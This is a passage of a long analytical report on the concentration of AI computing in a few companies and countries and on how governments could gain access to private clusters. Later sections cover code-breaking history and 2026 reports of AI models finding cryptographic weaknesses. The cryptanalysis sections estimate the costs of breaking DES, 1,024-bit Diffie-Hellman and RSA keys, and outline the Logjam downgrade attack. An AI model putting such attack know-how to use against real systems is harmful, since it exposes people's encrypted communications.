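Cottier and Bye worked mostly from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each roof and estimated how much heat those could remove, as a guide to the power of the computers inside. They left out one part of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that three of the remaining four buildings were running. They then estimated which chips filled the buildings from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale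 and use. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The figure for Colossus 2 is also unstable. Epoch AI raised it by a third on 27 November, from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Horinger's share is therefore now about 5.5 percent, and its confidence range corresponds to a share of 2 to 10 percent.

| Measure | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Ratio |
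|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 585,000 | 113,000 | 5.2 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.5 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 | 81,000 | 18 |
| Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | 0.84 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Huawei has fewer chips at Horinger than Colossus 2 has, and each one does less computing. Its main chip there, the Ascend 910C, also uses much more energy per operation, so Horinger needs two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. With its present mix of chips, Horinger would need about 3.1 gigawatts to match Colossus 2.

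China could probably supply that power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of power generation as its main strength against the United States in AI. Electricity is also a small part of Horinger's cost. Supplying its 170 megawatts all year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $150 million, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion. If Huawei's chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, Huawei would save roughly $90 million a year.

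Huawei could not supply enough chips to match Colossus 2. That would take more than 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as NVIDIA. Epoch AI says Huawei's output currently depends mostly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, and expects the constraint to start shifting towards the performance of each chip by 2028. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to both that memory and advanced chipmaking.

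SpaceX, by contrast, could buy the chips but did not want to wait for a grid connection, so it installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 and that Colossus 2 will eventually reach 2.1 million, which would leave the ratio between them about the same. China has the fastest machine on the TOP500, but no known Chinese AI site has a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

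### How concentrated AI computing is

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI reached these figures by estimating how many chips each manufacturer had sold and assigning those chips to buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Google owned about a quarter of the total.

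This method has several weaknesses. Manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to a customer, who may be a server assembler, so a chip can appear in the figures weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Epoch informally assigns jointly owned sites to one company. The figures also leave out chips smuggled into China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that restricted chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which implies on the order of a million H100-equivalents, enough to lower the hyperscalers' share slightly.

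AI computing capacity is at least as concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States received 72 percent of all the capacity delivered since 2022, and China about 10 percent. The figures come from a database of chip imports, so smuggled chips are again the obvious gap. The figures also track where the hardware is rather than who uses it, and a Chinese company can rent computing in Malaysia as easily as an American one can.

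*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 individual machines found in company announcements, the TOP500 and other public sources. Companies' share of their total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The performance of the fastest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the fastest public ones.

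Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Public laboratories usually announce their machines, while Google, for example, rarely discloses where it uses its own chips. Industry's true share is therefore probably above 80 percent. In the same list, the United States has 75 percent of performance and China has 15 percent. Two different methods now put the US share at about three-quarters, but China's share is much less certain.

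### Owning, hosting and using

At the Abilene site in the United States, Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates began operating on 1 December with about 253,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI uses these chips too, but the Emirati company G42 owns them. The first site is therefore credited to Oracle and the second to G42 in figures by owner, and the two are credited to different countries in figures by location, although the same American company uses both.

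OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 percent of the total in operation, and Anthropic used a million or more. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half the total. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed its total power capacity. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to guess how much of each company's hardware went to its AI laboratory.

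Much of the rest does ordinary commercial work, such as choosing posts and adverts for Instagram. Smaller AI developers, image-generation companies and robotics companies also use some of it. Much of this hardware could switch to other tasks within days, so an owner could put more computing into a sudden large search than it currently uses for AI research.

Control can also pass between rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its direct competitor xAI. At Abilene, Oracle and OpenAI gave up a planned expansion in March after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that NVIDIA then helped bring Meta into talks about the land. O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI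 didn’t want* (2026) reports that Microsoft eventually took the site, with plans for two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that it will hold nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, more than OpenAI's campus next door.

### How fast capacity grows

The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest then was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, one-eighteenth of what Colossus 2 has now. At that rate, capacity would grow elevenfold in another two years. Epoch currently projects that Hyperion, a Meta site under construction, will have 5.2 million H100-equivalents, or just over 10^22 8-bit operations a second.

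The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of it is always less than a year old. Ownership shares from the end of 2025 therefore cover less than half of the hardware running today. At that rate, if a government buys a fixed amount of computing capacity and adds none for two years, its share of the world total falls to about a sixth of what it was.

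Pilz and colleagues found that growth in the leading machines came equally from more chips and better ones, each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year. Efficiency improved only 1.34-fold a year, so power demand doubled annually. Extending the trend, they projected that a leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought power would be the main obstacle, since no existing industrial site uses that much. Colossus 2 is already about 50 percent ahead of their trend. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*), but a lease is only an early step toward a working cluster.

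Funding may limit the growth of AI computing before electricity supply does. Epoch expected yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1 percent of the world's economic output. The leading developers have been increasing their computing about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the industry's total. Once their share can no longer grow, keeping that pace would require the industry's spending to more than double every year, which Epoch thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

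### How governments can use private clusters

A state that wants computing on this scale has to get it from companies, because the largest public machines are much smaller. The simplest way is to rent. The Measured AI newsletter *xAI's Colossus Cluster* lists the Pentagon among Colossus's customers, but this claim deserves little weight without stronger confirmation. It also puts Anthropic's rented share at about 325,000 GPUs. Epoch reports that Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, which works out at about $46,000 per GPU, or a little over $5 an hour. At that price, the $600 million that El Capitan cost would rent 13,000 GPUs for a year. Anthropic may be paying a large premium, so a patient buyer could pay less.

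Waiting for capacity is a problem in an emergency, however. Developers had already leased much of the best capacity when rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Secret work also needs a separate network and staff with security clearances, so a cloud company could not quickly move part of a shared campus into a secure facility the way the weapons laboratories moved El Capitan.

Governments control land, permits and often grid connections, so in a partnership they can offer to get a data centre running sooner, rather than offering money, and ask for a share of its computing in return. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models the finances of data centres in different countries and estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. If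 the cost rises in proportion to size, getting a gigawatt site running a year earlier is worth about $5 billion to its owner. The Department of Energy's offer of sites beside its laboratories follows this logic. The Department's planned Solstice machine would have a quarter of Abilene's likely number of GPUs.

Governments could get computing time faster through emergency powers. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that presidents could make companies fill defence orders before private ones, and has renewed it many times. The act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so an order for computing time seems possible, although a company might challenge it in court. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, which would make it difficult for Huawei to refuse a similar request.

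Such an order could achieve less when a cluster's owner and user are different companies. Oracle could hand over the chips at Abilene but not OpenAI's models or the engineers who know how to run them. A government that wanted to test billions of independent candidates with its own software might need only Oracle. If it wanted an advanced AI model to search for software flaws, it would need OpenAI too. The US government also could not simply requisition G42's chips in the Emirates.

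Governments and courts can also shut down a cluster, though doing so does not let them use it. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI, alleging that it was running gas turbines without air permits to power its Memphis data centres, the largest AI site in the world. The Mississippi regulator confirmed 46 turbines, and Cleanview, an energy data company, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

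### Countries without large clusters

Most American allies have very little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major known AI sites operating when the paper appeared in June 2026. Planned gigawatt sites in Australia and France would at best match what the leading companies had built years earlier.

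A country in this position can try to attract a large site. The Carnegie model suggests that speed matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. Doubling the price of power would cost an American site less than a one-year delay would, and removing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60 percent as much as that delay. Germany ranks last because projects there take longest. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects took a year less. The United States would fall from the top group to fifth if its projects took a year more.

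A government could also build a modest cluster of its own. At Abilene's cost of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, $600 million would buy roughly 20,000. Training a model like GPT-6 Astra on them would take nearly two years at 40 percent utilization, by which time it would be outdated. But the cluster could run many copies of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and those copies could do independent searches without anyone else's permission. A government worried about access to computing in a crisis may value that more than a foreign company's gigawatt campus on its soil.

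Renting computing capacity abroad is the cheapest option to start, but also the easiest for others to cut off, because the customer depends on the company that owns the chips and on the laws of the country that hosts them. Renting from different owners in several countries would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because there are so few owners to choose from.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI clusters together. They argue that countries hosting the largest clusters will influence who controls advanced AI and how people use it. If authoritarian states took the lead, they could use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad, and would be more likely to hide dangerous failures. No democracy can prevent this alone, in their view, because even the United States faces shortages of grid capacity, slow permits and local opposition. A coalition could build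 wherever power and land were available and share capital and supply chains.

The practical part of this argument is strong, because companies lose money while they wait for power and the United States will not always have the quickest connection. It is less clear that hosting brings influence. A host can tax a site, regulate it or cut off its power, but Abilene's owner and user are different companies, and either could move its next project elsewhere. The Carnegie model calculates returns to investors, not political control. It also ranks the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, level with the United States at the top, so commercial incentives alone would send some of the new clusters outside the coalition.

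### The danger of concentration in companies

A coalition of democracies would affect which countries have the clusters, but a handful of companies would still own and use them. Epoch illustrates where current trends could lead. If two developers use 20 percent of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the industry each year, they will use about 80 percent within five years. Epoch calls the calculation naive, and the spending limits described above could keep the developers' share well below 80 percent.

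Critics have good reasons to worry about this concentration. A company with a million H100-equivalents can search for software flaws or dangerous molecules on a scale few governments can match, and its managers decide what to search for. Outsiders have so little information about these sites that they estimate their size by counting rooftop fans. Governments that come to depend on the same companies may hesitate to regulate them. Theft or sabotage at one site could also affect a noticeable share of the world's computing, since Colossus 2 has nearly as much computing capacity as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

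Competition provides some protection because the five largest sites have five different owners, so no single company can refuse service to everyone. But four of the five serve Anthropic or OpenAI, and NVIDIA supplies most of the chips. The owners also rent capacity to one another, which gives them a reason to cooperate as well as compete.

Public ownership would not necessarily be safer. A government with sole control of the largest clusters could use them for surveillance or attack with less outside scrutiny than a company faces. Concentration makes some kinds of oversight easier, since inspectors would have only a few dozen sites to visit. To learn much there, however, they would need access to records of what users run, because a data center used to answer customers' questions looks the same from outside as one used to find ways to break into computers.

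A coalition could reduce both dangers if its members set conditions such as guaranteed computing time for public researchers and inspection rights for regulators before approving a site. Members have the most bargaining power while a company is waiting for a permit or a grid connection. Approving projects quickly, as the Carnegie paper advises, would shorten that period, so governments would need to prepare their terms in advance.

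## Code-breaking from the DES machine to 1,024-bit keys

The search for an encryption key is the easiest to quantify of all the searches that the owner of a large cluster might run. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. In an exhaustive search, the attacker tries them one by one until a message decrypts into something readable, which on average happens halfway through the list. The table gives the time needed to try every key.

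| Key length | Possible keys | At 10^18 trials a second | At 10^21 trials a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds | 72 microseconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days | 20 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years | 11 billion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^51 years | 4 × 10^48 years |

An exascale computer would not reach even the slower of these rates, because each trial takes many operations. To test a key for AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard, the most widely used cipher), a program derives a series of keys from it, puts a 16-byte block of data through ten or more rounds of substitution and mixing, and checks the result. If a trial took 1,000 simple operations, a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would need 38 years for the 80-bit search instead of 14 days. Bitcoin miners guess at about the faster rate in the table, but their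 chips cannot test encryption keys.

A thousandfold increase in computing power can make an 80-bit search practical, but not a 128-bit one. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, estimates that a 128-bit search would take enough energy to boil all the water on Earth. No state or company can break AES by brute force with its current or planned machines.

### The 1998 DES machine

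Before AES, the US government used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. Officials kept recommending DES for two decades. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that thousands of linked computers might decrypt one message in four months, which would be too slow to help in a kidnapping.

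Freeh was describing what volunteers had just done. The publisher O'Reilly reports that teams of up to 22,000 people, using more than 50,000 processors, had won earlier contests to find a DES key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties non-profit, suspected that dedicated hardware would be far cheaper. It accused the government of pressing industry to stay with DES or weaker ciphers "without revealing how easy it is to crack".

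EFF and two small firms built a machine from custom chips. Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms, says the machine had more than 37,000 search units working at once. Each unit tried about 2.5 million keys a second on part of the message and reported any key that produced plausible output. An ordinary PC then applied a stricter test to eliminate false matches.

On 15 July 1998, after 56 hours, the machine found the key to that year's contest message. It tested 92 billion keys a second and would have needed nine days to try them all, so EFF was somewhat lucky to find the right one after about a quarter of them. The project cost less than $250,000, mostly for one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. In January 1999 EFF combined the machine with a worldwide network of volunteers' computers. According to EFF (1999), together they tested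 more than 240 billion keys a second and found another key in just under 23 hours. Custom chips and home computers could share the work because each key can be tested independently.

O'Reilly's *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998) calls the machine the first "unclassified" hardware of its kind. An intelligence agency could have afforded one years earlier, but that doesn't prove any agency built one.

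Cheap, specialised hardware broke DES without any new mathematics, but the same approach fails against its successor, AES. The shortest AES key is 72 bits longer than a DES key, which multiplies an attacker's work by 4.7 × 10^21 while adding almost none for users.

### Shared primes and the Logjam study

Two strangers who want to use AES first have to agree on a key over a line that others can tap. One way is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which relies on powers of a number g, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. With g = 5 and p = 23, it works like this:

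1. Alice picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends the remainder of 5^6, which is 8.
2. Bob picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15, which is 19.
3. Alice raises 19 to the power 6 and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. Both get the remainder 2, which is their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 and has to work out one of the exponents. Trying every exponent is easy when the prime is 23 but infeasible when it has 1,024 bits. A faster method, the number field sieve, first collects a huge number of equations that link the exponents of small primes, then solves them to produce something like a table of logarithms. To break a particular exchange, the attacker rewrites the intercepted number in terms of entries in the table.

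Almost all the work goes into making the table, which depends only on the prime p. Millions of servers used the same few primes because standards recommended them and sharing them seemed harmless. In 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues worked out the consequences for the internet in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*.

The team began with 512-bit primes, a relic of 1990s US export rules that limited the strength of encryption in products for foreign customers. The computation for the most common one took about a week, after which they could break a connection in about a minute. Many web servers still accepted these short primes, though few people chose them. The team's attack, Logjam, altered the opening messages of a connection so that both sides fell back to the weak setting. With this one prime, it worked against 80 percent of the servers that supported the old export mode, and a university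 group could afford the whole effort.

For a 1,024-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues estimated that making the table would take 45 million core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), and that breaking each connection would then take about 30 core-days. They thought special-purpose hardware costing a few hundred million dollars could process one prime a year. Processing the most common prime would expose connections to 18 percent of the million most popular HTTPS sites. Processing a second would expose connections to 66 percent of VPN servers, which companies use to link their offices and remote staff, and 26 percent of servers using SSH, a protocol for controlling computers remotely.

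They expected that only a state would pay for the table. It is also of little use without bulk access to other people's traffic, which intelligence agencies have and criminals mostly lack. An eavesdropper could work passively, leaving no trace for the victims to find.

It is uncertain whether any state did this. Documents leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) describe a system for decrypting VPN traffic, and Adrian and colleagues found its design consistent with a broken 1,024-bit prime. But the design could also fit stolen passwords, tampered routers or faulty random numbers. None of the published documents describes the computation. Paul Wouters, who develops VPN software, objected that the 66 percent figure overstated how many connections were at risk.

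### Later records and the cost of a 1,024-bit key

The 2015 cost estimate now looks too high. In 2019 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues, including four of the Logjam team, solved the same kind of problem for a 795-bit prime in about 3,100 core-years. The usual rule of thumb for how the work grows with the size of the prime is

work ∝ exp(1.923 × (ln p)^(1/3) × (ln ln p)^(2/3))

By this rule, a 1,024-bit prime takes about 540 times as much work as a 795-bit one, or 1.7 million core-years. LineShine, with 13.8 million cores, would need about six weeks if its cores were as fast as those used for the record. At one cent per core-hour, the work would cost about $150 million, so a large cloud company could do it too.

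These figures are rough because the formula ignores memory and network limits. Volunteers could share the work of collecting the equations, since each part can be done independently. Solving the equations requires repeatedly multiplying by an enormous sparse matrix, which is tightly coupled and memory-intensive, much like HPCG. A government supercomputer is better suited to that step than to testing keys.

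The number field sieve also attacks RSA, another widely used public-key system, whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. In the best-documented factoring record, from February 2020, Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, in about 2,700 core-years. Each RSA key has its own number, so an attacker has no shared table to exploit and must repeat the full computation for every key. The table applies the formula to longer keys, again assuming that LineShine's cores would match those used in the record.

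| RSA key | Core-years | Time on LineShine | Time on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 2,700 | under 2 hours | 6 seconds |
| 1,024 bits | 540,000 | 2 weeks | 21 minutes |
| 2,048 bits | 6 × 10^14 | 46 million years | 46,000 years |

Doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work of breaking it by more than a billion, so a zettascale machine, which is a thousand times faster than an exascale one, would offset only a small part of the increase.

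Logjam was equally simple to fix. Browser makers stopped accepting the shortest primes, and the 2018 version of TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, allows none below 2,048 bits. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, considers the old Diffie-Hellman settings essentially gone from websites and SSH. These changes don't protect messages that an agency recorded earlier.

Adrian and colleagues also recommended moving to elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, which uses points on a curve instead of remainders, and most of the web did so. No equivalent of the sieve was known for well-chosen curves. The best attack on a 256-bit curve took about 2^128 steps, so a short key gave as much security as 128-bit AES.

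### SHA-1 collisions on rented graphics cards

Better mathematics can also break a system without a large machine. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits. A digital signature usually covers the fingerprint, not the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

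Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts, rather than 2^160, because any two files with the same hash count. For the same reason, a class of 23 pupils has an even chance of a shared birthday. Over about fifteen years, cryptographers found ways to control the differences between two files so that they cancel out inside the hash function. Marc Stevens and colleagues used these methods and a large amount of Google's computing power to produce the first SHA-1 collision, published in 2017.

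In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two files begins. Renting 900 gaming GPUs for two months cost them about $75,000. They estimated that with lower rental prices and no false starts it would have cost $45,000, and that a simple collision would cost $11,000. Their method took about 2^63.4 steps, roughly 100,000 times fewer than brute force. At the price per step implied by the $45,000 estimate, brute force would have cost about $4.5 billion, which only a state or one of the largest companies could have afforded.

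### What AI models found in 2026

People took many years to undermine the security of SHA-1. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks by the company's Claude Mythos Preview model that exploit the mathematics of an algorithm rather than a programmer's mistake.

The first is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST, the US standards institute, was then evaluating. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that experts had examined HAWK for two years before the model found a hidden symmetry, after working largely alone for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, HAWK-256, the symmetry cut the work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the running time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server.

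That is a 67-million-fold reduction. If operations in the old and new attacks take about the same time, the old attack would have taken the server 28,000 years and LineShine about ten weeks. Birch says the discovery cost about $100,000 in computing time. Most of that must have gone on running the model, since the attack itself uses only 355 core-hours. That is expensive for a hobbyist, but anyone who reads about the discovery can repeat the attack for a few dollars.

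The full-strength versions held up better. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports that HAWK-512 fell from its target of 128 bits of security to at most 108, and speculatively to 81. A scheme has x bits of security if breaking it takes as much computation as trying every x-bit AES key. At 10^21 trials a second, 108 bits would take 10,000 years and 81 bits 40 minutes, so HAWK-512 could be anywhere from safe to worthless. Its designers withdrew it from NIST's process.

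The second attack is 200 to 800 times faster than an existing one on AES, but only when the cipher runs seven of its ten rounds. It also needs the target to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. Aumasson, a cryptographer, sees no threat to AES and thinks it may matter more that the model found nothing stronger. Even with an 800-fold speedup against the full cipher, a zettascale search would take more than 13 million years.

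A single researcher with AI agents can also find flaws that need hardly any computing to exploit. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents propose and test attacks on published designs, then checked the evidence for each one. Eight designs failed, all of them research proposals rather than ciphers in wide use. One was a commitment scheme, a kind of digital sealed envelope, which the sender could open to reveal any message. In every case the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the underlying hard problem, which remained unbroken.

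### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies then announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. These algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, which would be a separate way to recover RSA and elliptic-curve keys.

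Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they ruled out any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. Before the statement appeared, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement confirms that the weaknesses are real, but not that anyone can exploit them in practice.

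Guesses about which encryption is affected have shifted. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026), an AFP story, describes weeks of rumours centred on RSA. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after a briefing to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers from the NSA's guidance that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves.

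The NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones, but not RSA. The list is weaker evidence of a new worry about elliptic curves than it seems, because the NSA's existing rules for classified systems already excluded the algorithms on it. The advice on temporary substitutes is stronger evidence, because the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA, and even 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems. NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at only 112 bits of security, against 128 for a 256-bit curve. Without a new worry about the curve, the NSA would have little reason to prefer the nominally weaker algorithm, except perhaps compatibility with old equipment.

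Cook reports a more specific rumour, in which a new algorithm cuts the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. A 256-bit curve would then have about 85 bits of security. Nobody has confirmed this, and int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, a security blog that shares Valsorda's suspicion, points out that no public paper explains the weakness. The consequences are easy to calculate, however:

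| Security of a 256-bit curve | At 10^18 trials a second | At 10^21 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits, the old estimate | 11 trillion years | 11 billion years |
| 85 bits, the rumour | 15 months | 11 hours |

If the rumour is right, an attack that was impossible with any amount of hardware is now possible with enough of it. Cook roughly estimates the cost at $10 million to $1 billion, with a middle figure of about $100 million for energy. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, $100 million buys about a month of electricity for the computing equipment at Colossus 2. States and the largest companies could pay that for a few valuable keys, but a criminal gang would struggle to. Nearly everyone uses the same few curves, so the cost per key could fall steeply if most of the work depended only on the curve and could be reused, as with Logjam. A 384-bit curve would still have 128 bits of security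 under the rumoured attack.

Governments can try to keep the method secret. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who say the NSA is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. OpenAI's research chief had already told staff in November to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the NSA has already made the companies halt this research, and argues that the halt is unwise and will not work.

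A short halt is easier to defend than a long one. It gives companies time to replace vulnerable keys before a working method spreads, and a method is far easier to steal or leak than a cluster. But the American companies cannot stop a laboratory elsewhere from finding the same weakness, as their joint statement acknowledges, and two of them found such weaknesses separately within months. A long ban would also stop the defensive work that uncovered the problem.

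Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027. A June executive order gives US organisations until 2030 to replace the key exchange in their most important systems and until 2031 to replace the signatures. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, and new keys will not protect messages they have already collected.

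## Folding@home and the Bitcoin network

In 1999 volunteers lent EFF their home computers to help find a DES key. Folding@home, a research project founded the following year, uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. By its own count, it passed one exaflop/s in March 2020, two years before Frontier did so on the TOP500 list.

Proteins constantly change shape, and a drug can sometimes attach to a shape that appears only briefly. Folding@home simulates these changes on volunteers' devices. Volunteers install a program that downloads a short piece of simulation, called a work unit, and sends back the result. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months when it turned to the coronavirus.

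### How Folding@home counted an exaflop

Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* (2020) reported that the project announced on 25 March 2020 that it had passed one exaflop/s. That day its website showed about 1.5 exaflop/s from nearly 430,000 GPUs and 4.63 million CPU cores. AnandTech's *Folding at Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) explains that the site counted every device that had returned work in the past 50 days. Many of those devices were switched off at any given moment.

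Zimmerman and colleagues later counted only devices active within a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores at the peak. Nobody measured their speed directly. The team multiplied each count by an assumed speed in teraflop/s:

total = GPUs × 3.53 + CPU cores × 0.0127

With these rounded counts the formula gives 1.05 exaflop/s, close to the published 1.01.

The project's GPU figure counts the operations an ordinary PC processor would have needed, but a GPU can compute some functions, such as a square root, in fewer. Counting the operations the GPUs performed lowers their assumed speed to 1.672 teraflop/s and the total to 0.53 exaflop/s. However, 1.672 teraflop/s is a third of what a good gaming card from 2014 could do, so the real total may well have been higher.

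The arithmetic was also mostly 32-bit. Gaming cards of that period were many times slower at 64-bit work, so Folding@home was never exascale in the sense that Frontier is. It could not have run HPL either, because HPL requires processors to exchange data constantly.

By mid-April, Folding@home's stated capacity was 2.4 exaflop/s, more than the 500 listed supercomputers combined. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* (2020) notes, however, that the organisers could not prepare work fast enough to keep everyone busy. Results arrived at about 6 terabytes an hour, or 1.7 gigabytes a second, which is about 1/120 of the speed of a single LineShine node's network link.

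### Splitting one protein among a million computers

A protein simulation is hard to divide among computers because each step starts from the result of the one before, so extra computers cannot run later steps early. Zimmerman and colleagues used steps of 4 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) in preparing their simulations. At that step length, the 0.1 seconds of protein motion they eventually collected would take 25 trillion steps.

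The team instead ran many short simulations and combined them statistically. For the spike, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells, the procedure was:

1. Run 22 simulations of 40 nanoseconds each on Microsoft's cloud.
2. Sort the resulting shapes into groups and count how often the protein moves from one group to another.
3. Start another batch from the shapes most likely to reveal something new, here those in which the spike had opened furthest, and repeat for 22 rounds.
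4. Send a varied selection of shapes to the volunteers, whose computers simulate what happens next from each one.

The counts from step 2 make up a Markov state model, which gives the long-run share of time the protein spends in each shape. For example, if a closed protein opened in one interval out of 1,000 and an open one closed in one out of 100, the protein would be open about 9 percent of the time. No single computer has to simulate the protein long enough to observe that percentage.

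In the simulations, the spike opened much further than laboratory images had shown. That explained how a known antibody could attach to a part of the spike that looked buried. The team also found more than 50 "cryptic pockets", temporary hollows where a drug might bind, including two on the enzyme that cuts the virus's proteins to size.

The antibody result is stronger than the pocket result because it matches laboratory evidence. The pockets are predicted hollows in a simulated protein, and developing a medicine from one would take much more work. The team published all its data, and users included the COVID Moonshot, an international effort to develop a patent-free antiviral.

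### Bitcoin mining as a search

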